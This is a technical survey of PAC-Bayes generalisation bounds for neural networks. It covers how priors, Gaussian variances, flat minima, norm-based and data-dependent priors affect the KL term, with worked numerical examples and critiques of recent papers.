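No prior can give good certificates on all data sets. If we replace the MNIST labels with random digits, any predictor fixed beforehand has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of making fewer than 1.65% mistakes, by the same calculation that applied to random predictors and real labels. The weight that any prior puts on predictors with such low error, averaged over the random labellings, is therefore also below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

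On the real labels, the simple form can certify 1.5% only if the weight is at least 5×10⁻¹¹. The minimum for the 2007 form is hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, but still far larger than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. A prior that gives a good certificate must therefore favour the real labelling over a typical random one by an enormous factor, and the user has to build in this preference before seeing the data. The prior that labels every image independently has the same distribution of training errors for every labelling, so its best certificate is the same for real digits as for noise.

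Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that the prior cannot be merely a numerical device. The bound is valid whether or not anyone believes the prior, as McAllester stressed. But anyone who expects the bound to be tight is assuming that the prior suits the task, and the size of the KL term shows how well it does.

They doubt that deep networks have a natural prior of this kind. If the weights of a very wide network are random Gaussian numbers with the usual scaling, its output becomes less sensitive to the input as layers are added. Nearly all networks drawn from such a prior then do no better than a constant guess.

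### Why the KL term need not grow with the model

The best posterior only moves weight between levels of training error, so its KL term is a divergence between two one-dimensional distributions, however many parameters the model has. Picard-Weibel and colleagues use this to explain why larger networks did not have larger KL terms in some published experiments. The priors in those experiments came from training on part of the data, and the larger networks were already more accurate after this training. There was less to gain from moving weight, so the posterior stayed closer to the prior. The bound does not explain why the larger networks were more accurate. If the prior is fixed without data, the researchers expect the KL term to grow with the model when the extra parameters mostly add bad predictors.

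But extra parameters need not do so, because many settings of a large network's weights compute the same function. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a small "teacher" network produces the labels, and ask how often a random larger network computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the prior makes all values equally likely.

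A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has 102,001 parameters. Let Q be 16, and suppose the teacher has only 10 hidden neurons. The large network matches the teacher if ten of its neurons copy the teacher's incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, the output bias also matches, and the other 990 outgoing weights are zero. This fixes 1,010 incoming weights and biases, plus 1,001 parameters in the output layer. The other 99,990 parameters can have any value because they feed neurons that don't affect the output.

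The prior weight on networks equivalent to the teacher is therefore at least 16⁻²⁰¹¹. A posterior over all networks without training errors has a KL term of at most 2,011·log 16, or 5,576. (The paper prints this inequality backwards.) A posterior on a single setting of the weights would have a KL term of 282,807. With 60,000 examples, the first posterior gets a certificate of 8.9% from the 2007 form of the bound. Doubling the hidden layer doubles the number of parameters but raises the limit on the KL term by only half, to 8,348, and the certificate becomes 13%. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the limit can depend even less on width, by a large margin, in deeper networks with an extra scaling parameter on each neuron.

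They also prove a guarantee for one network drawn from this posterior, which is the network a user would get by drawing random networks until one fits the training data. If p̃ is the prior weight on networks equivalent to the teacher, this search takes at most about 1/p̃ draws on average. The candidates are all drawn without using the data, so a union bound over them adds a term of about log(1/p̃). The number of examples needed therefore grows much more with the teacher's size than with the network's. The argument depends on a narrow teacher existing, and for natural images or text nobody knows how narrow the smallest teacher is.

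Direct measurements for real networks are harder. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move a trained network's weights in random directions until its behaviour changes noticeably, then convert the distances into a volume. Their prior is the distribution used to initialise the weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the prior weight of the surrounding region is about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸), which gives a KL term of about 830 million. With a KL term that large, the simple form would need more than 400 million independent examples to fall below 1, even with zero training loss.

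This figure overstates the KL term that a bound would need. It covers only one region around one trained network, while the prior's weight on good predictors includes every other region where the network does equally well. The region is also narrow, since the outputs inside it must stay very close to the trained model's, and the method tends to underestimate volumes. Scherlis and Belrose's comparisons between networks are more reliable. Networks that had overfitted and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than those that generalised well, which fits the view that a prior on the weights already favours simpler functions.

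### The ideal prior

For the bound averaged over samples, the ideal prior is ρ̄, the average of the posterior over all possible samples. By the identity given earlier, the expected KL term is then the mutual information between the sample and the predictor, and any other prior π adds KL(ρ̄‖π) to it. Catoni notes that in favourable cases the ideal prior is concentrated near the predictors with the lowest population risk. A flat prior has a larger KL term because it also puts weight on predictors that the learning algorithm would rarely choose.

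*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) defines mutual information as the smallest expected KL term over all priors. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) minimises a PAC-Bayes bound that holds for any prior over the choice of prior, replacing the KL term with mutual information.

The prior that is best on average can give a looser bound than a uniform prior on a particular sample. Suppose a learner chooses among a hundred predictors, picking the same one on 90% of samples and each of the other 99 equally often on the rest. The best prior on average gives the favourite a weight of 0.9 and each of the others about 0.001. Its KL term is 0.11 when the learner picks the favourite and 6.90 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.78. The uniform prior's KL term is always 4.61, so it gives the tighter bound on the 10%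 of samples where the learner picks another predictor.

### Relabelling the predictors

The KL term compares each predictor's prior and posterior weights, and its value doesn't depend on which predictor has which pair of weights. In the earlier table, predictor C had a prior weight of 0.25 and a posterior weight of 0.80, and the KL term was 0.678. It would be the same whether C had learned the shapes of the digits or memorised the training images.

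Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Applying the same invertible relabelling of the predictors to both prior and posterior doesn't change the KL term, so it doesn't change Catoni's bound on the gap between risk and training error. Any preference for simple, smooth or otherwise sensible predictors must therefore come from the prior.

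They illustrate the general problem with functions whose inputs and outputs are the integers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. Someone observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit the observations, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives 9. Most people would guess the first. One prior could be spread evenly over the 361 functions of the form ax + b, which include the first function, and another over the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the second. With either prior, a posterior concentrated on the function that fits has a KL term of log 361, or 5.89, so the two priors give the same certificate for different predictions.

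With only three examples, neither certificate is very useful. With more examples, the two priors give different certificates because the training errors differ. If the true function is f(x) = x, no function of the second kind agrees with it on more than three of the 19 inputs, so the second prior puts no weight on good predictors and its certificate is poor. If the true function is the cubic one, the first prior has the same problem.

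If the prior is spread evenly over all functions, the observations don't help predict values at other points. Of the functions that agree with the three observations, exactly one nineteenth take each possible value at 0. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience can't settle the choice of prior either, because working out which priors suit future problems is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They propose a prior that gives more weight to shorter computer programs, which may use all the information already available to the user. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and a program's weight depends on the programming language.

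## Gaussian priors: centre, variance and number of parameters

A prior over a network's weights can be much simpler than one over all programs. The usual choice is a Gaussian with independent weights, each with variance σ², and a centre m₀ such as zero or the random initial weights. The usual posterior is also Gaussian, with the trained weights m as its centre and variance s² for each weight. Drawing a predictor from it means adding independent noise of variance s² to each trained weight.

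### The two parts of the KL term

For d weights,

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m − m₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·(s²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s²)),

where ‖m − m₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. A version for Gaussians with any covariance appears in the work of Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*.

The first part of the KL term comes from moving the centre, and it falls as σ² grows. The second part comes from the mismatch between the variances. Each weight adds the same amount to it, which is zero when s² = σ². If the posterior variance is a hundredth of the prior variance, each weight adds 1.81, so a network with a million weights has a KL term of at least 1.8 million even if its centre has not moved.

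A larger σ² makes the move cheaper but, once σ² exceeds s², makes the mismatch worse. To find the best value, set the derivative of the KL term with respect to σ² to zero:

−(‖m − m₀‖² + d·s²)/(2σ⁴) + d/(2σ²) = 0, so σ² = s² + ‖m − m₀‖²/d.

This is the average squared distance between a weight drawn from the posterior and its prior centre. Putting it back into the formula leaves

KL(ρ‖π) = (d/2)·log(1 + ‖m − m₀‖²/(d·s²)).

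Suppose a model has 1000 weights, training moves them a squared distance of 100, and the posterior variance is 0.01. The best prior variance is then 0.11. The last column of the table gives the gap between the training error and the simple form of Catoni's bound, with n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the best λ for each KL term.

| Prior variance σ² | Cost of the move | Cost of the mismatch | KL term | Gap |
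|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 3,349 | 53,349 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0.204 |
| 0.11 | 455 | 744 | 1,199 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,808 | 1,858 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,954 | 2,959 | 0.157 |

Choosing σ² too small increases the KL term more than choosing it too large by the same factor. A prior variance c times the best one adds (d/2)·(1/c − 1 + log c) to the KL term. With d = 1000, a variance ten times too large adds 701, and one ten times too small adds 3,349.

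### Paying for a tuned variance

The best σ² depends on m and s², which come from the training data, so the user cannot simply plug it in. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) derives the formula above and then points out this problem. As with λ, the solution is to use a grid of G values, which adds log G to the complexity term. The proof in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) uses such a grid for the prior variance and a second parameter together.

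Larger models need a finer grid, because a σ² that is off by a factor c close to 1 adds about (d/4)·(log c)² to the KL term. With 1000 weights and values spaced by a factor of two, using the nearest value can add up to 34. With 300 values, each about 7% above the last, the grid covers a billionfold range of variances and using the nearest value adds at most 0.3. Choosing among the 300 values adds another log 300, or 5.7, and the gap in the example rises only from 0.1001 to 0.1003. Choosing a separate variance for each of ten layers would add ten times as much as choosing one, or 57.

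Dziugaite and Roy use the infinite list c·exp(−j/b), for j = 1, 2, 3, …, and assign the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability. They let σ² vary continuously during training and then round it to a value on the list. The 2020 paper spaces its values by a factor of exp(1/d), so rounding adds at most 0.5 to the KL term. Its union bound adds at most 2·log(6n + 3d), which is 26 in the example and would be 30 for a million weights. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses the same technique. Tuning the prior variance therefore loosens the bound very little.

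### Flat minima

The posterior variance has no such easy answer. The KL term favours an s² close to σ², but noise in the weights usually raises the training error. Near a minimum of a smooth loss, the average training loss under the posterior is roughly r(m) + s²H/2, where H is the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to each weight. A minimum is flat if H is small. Minimising this expression plus KL/λ over s² gives

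1/s² = 1/σ² + λH/d.

In the example with σ² = 0.11 and λ = 24,000, the best posterior variance is 0.01 if H is 3.8. The noise then adds 0.019 to the training loss, and the bound is 0.119 above the loss of the trained network without noise. If the minimum is ten times flatter, the best variance is 0.055, the KL term falls from 1,199 to 551, and the bound is only 0.084 above the loss without noise.

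The idea is older than its use in PAC-Bayes bounds. Dziugaite and Roy trace it to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993 and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, who argued in terms of description length. Weights in a sharp minimum need many digits, because small rounding errors spoil the predictions, while weights in a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely. The Gaussian KL term likewise grows with precision: when s is much smaller than σ, halving s adds about log 2 per weight, or one bit.

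If the posterior can have a different variance for each weight, the formula also applies to each weight separately. A weight with no effect on the loss keeps the prior variance, and if its centre has not moved either, it adds nothing to the KL divergence. Langford and Caruana set such variances for small networks by changing one weight at a time until the training error had risen by, for example, 1%. Dziugaite and Roy explain that this fails in large networks because a single weight often has a negligible effect. They instead train the variances together with the weights, by gradient descent on the bound.

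Flatness means little without reference to the prior. ReLU activations output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change any prediction. The first layer then looks a hundred times flatter and the second a hundred times sharper. The KL term stays the same if the prior's standard deviations change by the same factors. Otherwise, the certificate changes even though the predictor is the same.

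A flat minimum also doesn't remove the parameter count by itself. The 2020 paper introduces a training method that seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood, out to a radius ρ, has low loss (ρ is a distance here, not a posterior). Its theorem limits the risk by the worst training loss within that radius plus a term of about

√(d·log(1 + ‖m‖²/ρ²)/n).

With a million weights and 60,000 examples, this is below 1 only if ρ is more than four times the length of the weight vector. The experiments used ρ between 0.01 and 0.2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the resulting networks, though it may motivate the method.

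### Where d·log n comes from

Alquier works through a case where nothing is known about flatness. He assumes only that the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two settings of the weights. Noise of variance s² moves the weights a distance of at most s√d on average, so it raises the training loss by at most L·s·√d. To make this small for large n, he sets s = σ/√n. The noise then costs at most Lσ√(d/n), and the mismatch part of the KL term becomes

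(d/2)·(1/n − 1 + log n), which is at most (d/2)·log n.

So the d·log n comes from shrinking the variance by a factor of n in each of d directions, at a price of ½·log n per direction. Alquier limits the length of m to some B so that he can fix λ in advance. With the prior centred at zero, the bound on a loss between 0 and 1 is then, for every m no longer than B,

r(m) + Lσ√(d/n) + √((B²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·log n + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

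With B² = 100 and the other numbers from the example, the square root is 0.223, compared with 0.100 when s² could be 0.01. With n = 60,000, it exceeds 1 for any model with more than about 21,800 weights, however small L is, partly because the choice s = σ/√n ignores L. Alquier notes that one could minimise over s instead, and a loss that changes little with the weights would then allow much wider noise.

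### Narrow priors and equal variances

Giving the prior the same small variance as the posterior removes the variance-mismatch term from the KL divergence. This leaves ‖m − m₀‖²/(2σ²), which has no factor of d but becomes large even for small moves of the centre. To keep the gap at 0.1 in the example, the KL term can be at most 1,197, so the centre can move at most √(2σ²·1197). That distance is 16 for σ² = 0.11 but only 0.49 for σ² = 0.0001, and training needed a distance of 10. Under the noise formula, the posterior variance s² also can't exceed σ². A very narrow prior therefore gives a good certificate only if its centre already predicts well, for example because it is a model trained on other data.

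Giving the prior and posterior equal variances works much better when the predictor tolerates a lot of noise. Catoni does this in his 2012 notes for linear classifiers, which answer "yes" or "no" according to the sign of the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance 1/β, and the posterior is the same Gaussian shifted to θ, so the KL term is β‖θ‖²/2. Noise in θ affects the answer for an input x only through its component along x, which has variance 1/β regardless of the number of coordinates in θ.

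To get a guarantee for θ itself rather than for noisy copies, Catoni counts a margin error whenever the margin y⟨θ, x⟩/‖x‖ is at most 1, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. Let φ be the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds √β. If θ gets x wrong, its margin is at most zero, so a noisy copy makes a margin error on x with probability at least 1 − φ. The risk of θ is therefore at most the noisy margin risk divided by 1 − φ. A training example on which θ has a margin above 2 adds at most φ to the noisy margin error.

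Suppose that y times the cosine of the angle between θ and x exceeds 0.1 on each of 60,000 training examples. The classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of θ, so we can scale θ to length 20, which raises every margin above 2. With β = 9, fixed in advance, φ is 0.00135 and the KL term is 1,800. By the Seeger-Maurer bound, the single classifier θ then has a risk of at most 3.5%, in any number of dimensions.

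The objective of a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide margin, has the same structure. It adds a penalty on ‖θ‖² to a loss for examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and Catoni derives a bound in which that penalty is the KL term. Catoni's 2007 monograph contained margin bounds for these machines, and *PAC-bayes bounds for supervised classification* (2015) proves new ones that follow earlier work by Langford and Shawe-Taylor and by McAllester.

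### When the number of weights matters

For general models, the effect of d depends on how the tolerable noise changes as the model grows. In the table, the squared distance is always 100 and each entry uses the best prior variance. In the middle column, each weight tolerates a variance of 0.01 at every model size. In the last column, the model tolerates a total variance fixed at d·s² = 10.

| Weights | KL term, fixed noise per weight | KL term, fixed total noise |
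|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| 10,000 | 3,466 | 11,989 |
| 100,000 | 4,766 | 119,895 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,975 | 1,198,948 |

If the noise per weight is fixed, the KL term is at most ‖m − m₀‖²/(2s²) = 5,000, because log(1 + x) is at most x. If the total noise is fixed instead, the KL term grows in proportion to d.

This is consistent with the result of Picard-Weibel and colleagues that the KL term of the best posterior is a divergence between two distributions over training errors, however many weights there are. The best posterior, the Gibbs posterior ρ̂, is usually not Gaussian. Restricting the search to Gaussians raises the bound by KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ, where ρ is the chosen Gaussian, and this excess may grow with d. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect their analysis to carry over if the best Gaussian is close to the best posterior.

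A small part of the excess in the KL term arises because a Gaussian posterior covers only one copy of the trained network. Reordering the hidden neurons gives other copies that compute the same function. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100! equivalent orderings, and covering them all would lower the KL term by at most log(100!), or about 364. That is less than 0.005 for each of the network's 79,510 parameters.

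*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the Gaussian posterior with the prior restricted to a ball around the trained predictor, so the KL term is the logarithm of one over the ball's prior weight. If the ball is a small region of weight space with radius ε, its prior weight falls roughly like ε to the power d, so the KL term again grows with the number of parameters d. If distance is measured between predictions instead, the ball contains every setting of the weights that gives nearly the same predictions, and its prior weight can fall much more slowly as ε shrinks. The paper calls the resulting measure a pointwise dimension and shows that, for a suitable radius, restricting the prior to such a ball gives a posterior close to the best one.

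### Norm-based bounds

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (January 2026), Yi, Jin and colleagues tried to replace the parameter count with the norms of the weight matrices. They count a training example as an error unless the correct class beats every other class by a margin γ. They choose the noise so that, with probability at least one half, it changes no output by γ/4 or more on any input. This gives a guarantee for the trained network without noise.

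The noise may have a different variance in each direction, and a "sensitivity matrix" A limits how much it can change the output. The best covariance is σ²(I + c·AᵀA)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and c grows with ‖m‖²/γ². As in the formula for flat minima, the variance is large only in directions where the output hardly changes. Since σ² depends on the trained weights, choosing it also requires a grid and a union bound.

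Their bounds on the gap have the form √(B²·F·Φ/(γ²n)), up to a constant factor. B is the largest length of an input, and F depends on what one assumes about A. Φ is the product of the squares of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, times a sum that measures how many directions each layer uses. The table is for a network with three layers, 100 neurons per layer and ten classes, with n = 60,000. The unknown constant is set to 1, γ to B, and Φ to 3, its smallest value for layers that don't stretch their input. No real network for ten classes would be this favourable.

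| Assumption | F | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise everywhere (earlier bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues) | depth²·width·log(depth·width) | 0.51 |
| Diagonal A | depth²·width² | 2.12 |
| Low-rank A | depth²·(number of classes) | 0.07 |

The diagonal case needs no special assumption but, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, is worse than the earlier bound for wide networks. The improvement comes entirely from the low-rank case. For a given input, the ten outputs depend, to first order, on only ten directions in each layer's weights, but these directions differ between inputs, and A must be the same for all inputs.

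The problem appears even in a single-layer network with one output, ⟨w, x⟩. For each input x, the output is sensitive only to changes in w along x. A rank-one matrix covers only one direction, so noise at right angles to it still changes the output on other inputs. The low-rank bound therefore holds only if the same few directions matter for all inputs. Yi and colleagues state that a structured bound applies only to networks that fit its matrix, and that other networks need the diagonal form. Their main text includes no measurements of whether trained networks fit.

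The constant isn't close to 1 either. In their derivation, the gap has a factor of 4 in front of the square root, and 1/σ² contains a factor of about 65. If we bound the noise as in their diagonal proof, these two factors alone multiply the gap by about 23, which would turn 0.07 into 1.5.

### Priors on the data distribution

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) proposes putting the prior on the data distribution instead of the network's weights. The prior and posterior are both Dirichlet processes, and each draw from a Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over infinitely many points with random probabilities. The prior's points come from a fixed distribution, while the posterior puts most of its probability on the observed examples. Training a network on each draw turns both into distributions over networks.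 Applying the same procedure to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the KL term for the networks is at most the KL divergence between the two Dirichlet processes.

This step is correct and doesn't involve the number of weights, but the next step is wrong. To get a number, the paper sorts the inputs into 256 cells and computes the KL divergence between the two random distributions over cells. Sorting into cells is itself a procedure, so by the same inequality the result is at most the KL divergence between the full processes. It therefore doesn't give the upper bound on the networks' KL term that the proof needs. The paper notes in its limitations that the exact divergence is the supremum over all partitions.

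With the paper's spread-out base distribution, this supremum is infinite, because every draw from the posterior gives positive weight to the exact training images and a draw from the prior does so with probability zero. The valid version of the bound is therefore vacuous.

For six networks trained on MNIST, with between 7,850 and 4,203,522 weights, every reported certificate equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. The penalty depends only on how many training images fall into each cell, so it would be the same for random labels. A learner that memorises 60,000 random digit labels has a training error of zero and a true error of 90%, but its certificate would be 8.7%. With a single cell, the computed KL term is zero and the certificate would be 0.9%.

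The comparison also puts Gaussian priors at a disadvantage. The paper fixes the prior variance at 1 and measures how much noise each network tolerates before its accuracy drops by three points. For the five larger networks, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.048, so the mismatch between the prior and posterior variances adds 2.54 nats per weight to the KL divergence. For the largest network, this totals 10.7 million nats and produces a gap of 943%, nearly all of the reported 947%.

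Suppose the model's weights have a squared length of 500 (the paper doesn't report the value). With the best prior variance, about 0.0024, the KL term would be 106,000 and the gap 94%. That is ten times smaller, but the guarantee is still useless. Centring the prior on the initial weights could reduce the gap further.

The paper argues that tolerable noise shrinks exponentially with depth, but the measured value is 0.048 for both a two-layer network with 101,770 weights and a deep one with 4.2 million. The identical values suggest a coarse search. If they are roughly right, these networks are closer to the case of fixed noise per weight, where a tuned Gaussian prior keeps the KL term below ‖m − m₀‖²/(2s²) for any number of weights.

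## Choosing the prior with the help of data

A Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights gives a large KL term mainly because training moves the weights far from their initial values. A centre near the trained weights would shrink the KL term, but finding one requires looking at data, and the prior must not depend on the examples used to compute r(θ).

For the prior variance, a grid fixed in advance was enough. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that a single fixed prior, the mixture of the grid's priors π_j with weights w_j, can replace the union bound over the grid. The mixture's density is at least w_j times that of π_j, so its KL term exceeds KL(ρ‖π_j) by at most log(1/w_j). This works for a few hundred variances but not for prior centres. With only two positions for each of a million parameters, there are 2^1,000,000 centres, and equal mixture weights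 make log(1/w_j) about 693,000.

To centre the prior well, the user has to build it from data. The three valid ways to do this are splitting the sample, tilting the prior towards low population risk, and choosing the prior with an algorithm whose output hardly depends on any single example.

### Splitting the sample

The user builds a prior π₁ from the first n₀ examples and computes the bound on the other n − n₀. Once the first part is fixed, π₁ is a fixed distribution and the remaining examples are independent of it, so the proof of Catoni's bound applies to them unchanged. Let r₂(θ) be the average loss on the second part. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors ρ simultaneously,

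E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r₂(θ)] + λ/(8(n − n₀)) + (KL(ρ‖π₁) + log(1/δ))/λ.

Matthias Seeger described the idea in 2002, and Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor applied it to support vector machines in 2006. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the corresponding version of the Seeger-Maurer bound, which needs at least eight examples in the second part. The user may also use the first part to choose λ, the prior variance and the network's design, since these are then fixed before the second part is used.

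The posterior may still use all n examples, because the bound holds for every posterior at once. Only r₂ must exclude the first part, because those examples were used to choose the prior. A test-set bound, in contrast, requires the final predictor to be trained without the held-out examples.

The price is a smaller n in the bound. Write K for KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) under a data-free prior π, and K₁ for the same sum under π₁. With the best λ in each case, the gap between training error and limit is √(K/(2n)) without the split and √(K₁/(2(n − n₀))) with it. At equal training error, the split therefore pays if

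K₁/K < (n − n₀)/n,

that is, if K shrinks by a larger factor than the sample does. The condition is the same for Catoni's 2007 bound, which depends on K and n only through K/n.

In the earlier example, a model had 1000 weights and 60,000 training examples. Training moved the weights a squared distance of 100, and the posterior variance was 0.01, which gave a KL term of 1,199 and a gap of 0.100. If half of the examples are used to choose the prior, K has to fall from 1,202 to below 601 for the gap to shrink. With the best prior variance, the trained weights must then be within a squared distance of 23 of the new prior centre. A squared distance of 4 gives a KL term of 168 and a gap of 0.053.

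If the posterior equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the gap is √(log(1/δ)/(2(n − n₀))), or 0.007 in this example. Hoeffding's inequality already gives this test-set bound for a predictor trained on the first half, so the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't improve on it.

### Does a split beat the best data-free prior?

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) compares splitting the sample with using the ideal data-free prior ρ̄, the average of the posterior over all possible samples. After a split, the ideal prior is the average of the posterior over all possible values of the second part, given the first. Its expected KL term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the second part adds about the predictor once the first part is known. The paper shows that this prior can give a tighter bound than ρ̄, and in some cases makes a vacuous bound non-vacuous.

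Ignoring log(1/δ), splitting the data gives a tighter bound than using ρ̄ as the prior on all of it if the first part carries more information per example about the predictor than the second part adds. Suppose a learner tries a million predictors on its first 1000 examples, keeps the best and ignores the other 9000. If each predictor is equally likely to be chosen, the KL term to ρ̄ is log 1,000,000, or 13.8, and the gap on all 10,000 examples is 0.029 for δ = 0.05. With a prior built from the first 1000 examples, the KL term is zero and the gap on the other 9000 is 0.013.

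A learner that treats all examples alike never meets this condition. Because the examples are independent, each one carries at least as much information about the predictor when the others are known as it does alone. The second part of the data therefore adds at least as much information per example as the first part carried.

Splitting the data can help such a learner for two other reasons. The user doesn't know ρ̄, and may only be able to work with a restricted family of priors, such as Gaussians with a fixed variance. A single data-free Gaussian has to cover every region where training might end up, but one built from half of the data only has to cover the region around one solution. The 2020 paper therefore also studies ideal priors within a restricted family.

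### Using both halves twice

*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) presents a refinement called a "cross-bounding" certificate, which it credits to Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues. Each half of the data is used to train a separate set of classifiers and a prior, and the error of the resulting posterior is measured on the other half. The theorem bounds the risk of any mixture of the two posteriors.

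This avoids held-out data, but splitting still loosens the bound because each posterior is evaluated on only half of the examples. A simple version of the argument also needs a union bound over the two halves, which adds log 2 to each K. The guarantee covers only the mixture. If each posterior makes half of the predictions and the bound on the mixture's risk is 0.1, one posterior could have a risk of 0.2.

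*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) proves a cross-bounding theorem for a single random draw of the voting weights, in the style of Catoni's single-draw bound. Many simple classifiers vote, and the prior and posterior are distributions over their weights. A voter family fixed in advance may be too crude for a hard task, but enlarging it adds dimensions to the weights and can loosen the bound. With cross-bounding, one can instead train a small set of suitable voters on each half of the data. The theorem bounds a weighted average of the risks of two votes, one drawn from each of the two posteriors.

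### Localised priors

The second method uses all n examples in the bound. The prior must not change with the sample, but it may depend on the population risk R, which is fixed although nobody knows it. Catoni starts from a flat prior π and replaces it with the prior π_R, which is proportional to

π(θ)·exp(−βR(θ)),

where the user fixes the positive number β in advance. This prior puts most of its weight on predictors with low risk. Catoni proposes it as a stand-in for ρ̄ when the posterior is a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature λ. The best β is probably below λ, since averaging over samples spreads the posterior out.

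Nobody can compute π_R, but the bound only needs an upper limit on KL(ρ‖π_R). Let π_r be the distribution proportional to π(θ)·exp(−βr(θ)), which the user can compute from the data, at least in principle. From the definition of the KL divergence,

KL(ρ‖π_R) = KL(ρ‖π_r) + β(E_ρ[R(θ)] − E_ρ[r(θ)]) + log E_π[exp(−βR(θ))] − log E_π[exp(−βr(θ))].

R is the average of r over samples, and log E_π[exp(−βr)] is convex in r, so by Jensen's inequality the difference log E_π[exp(−βR)] − log E_π[exp(−βr)] is at most zero on average. This leaves KL(ρ‖π_r) plus β times the gap between risk and training error.

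Putting this into the version of the simple bound that averages over samples, with λ = 2β, gives an inequality with the gap on both sides. The gap has weight one half on the right, so we can solve for it:

E_S[E_ρ[R(θ)]] ≤ E_S[E_ρ[r(θ)] + β/(2n) + KL(ρ‖π_r)/β].

The Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature β is π_r itself, so its KL term is zero. On average over samples, the bound on the true risk then exceeds the empirical risk by β/(2n).

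A one-parameter example shows how much a localised prior can shrink the KL term. Let θ be a number between 0 and 1 with risk R(θ) = θ, let π be uniform, and let ρ be proportional to exp(−λθ). Then KL(ρ‖π) is about log λ − 1, which is 3.6 at λ = 100 and 12.8 at λ = 1,000,000. If the localised prior π_R is proportional to exp(−βθ) with β = λ/2, then KL(ρ‖π_R) is about log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19, for both values of λ. As λ grows, ρ and π_R both concentrate near θ = 0, while π keeps most of its weight on predictors with much higher risk.

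### The guarantee with high probability

For a guarantee with probability 1−δ, Catoni replaces exp(−βR) with (1 + γR)^(−n), where γ = exp(β/n) − 1. The two are nearly equal if β is much smaller than n. The proof needs one inequality for the posterior relative to the localised prior and another for the difference between the two logarithms. Combining them with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality doubles the log(1/δ) term. Let α = 1 − exp(−λ/n), with γ < α, and let

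B = (λ − β)·E_ρ[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π_r) + 2·log(1/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

(1 − α·E_ρ[R(θ)])·(1 + γ·E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≥ exp(−B/n).

This is a quadratic inequality for the risk, and solving it gives the limit in Theorem 1.3.7 of the monograph. Since the left-hand side is at most exp(−(α − γ)·E_ρ[R(θ)]), the risk is also at most B/(n(α − γ)). Setting λ = 2β gives the simpler Corollary 1.3.9, for β below 0.48n:

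E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ (β·E_ρ[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π_r) + 2·log(1/δ)) / (n·(2 − exp(β/n) − exp(−2β/n))).

Localisation removes a factor of log n from the bound's rate. With a flat prior, the bound depends on the area under the Gibbs posterior's training-error curve from 0 to λ, but with a localised prior it depends only on the area from β to λ. Catoni considers models in which the curve exceeds its lowest value by about d/γ at inverse temperature γ, where d acts as the number of parameters. The excess area from 0 to λ is then roughly d·log(λ/d). When training errors are rare, the best λ grows in proportion to n, so the bound with a flat prior contains a term of order d·log(n/d)/n. With a localised prior and λ = 2β, the excess area is about d·log 2 for any n, so the rate is d/n.

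Suppose a model has 100 parameters, each uniform between 0 and 0.01 under π, and the training error is their sum. At large λ, the Gibbs posterior has a training error of about 100/λ. The table compares the bounds on this posterior's risk for δ = 0.05. The 2007 bound with the flat prior uses its best λ, the full localised theorem uses β = 0.22n and λ = 1.9n, and the corollary uses its best β, 0.23n.

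| Examples | 2007 bound, flat prior | Localised, full theorem | Localised, corollary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.431 | 0.437 | 0.870 |
| 6,000 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.114 |
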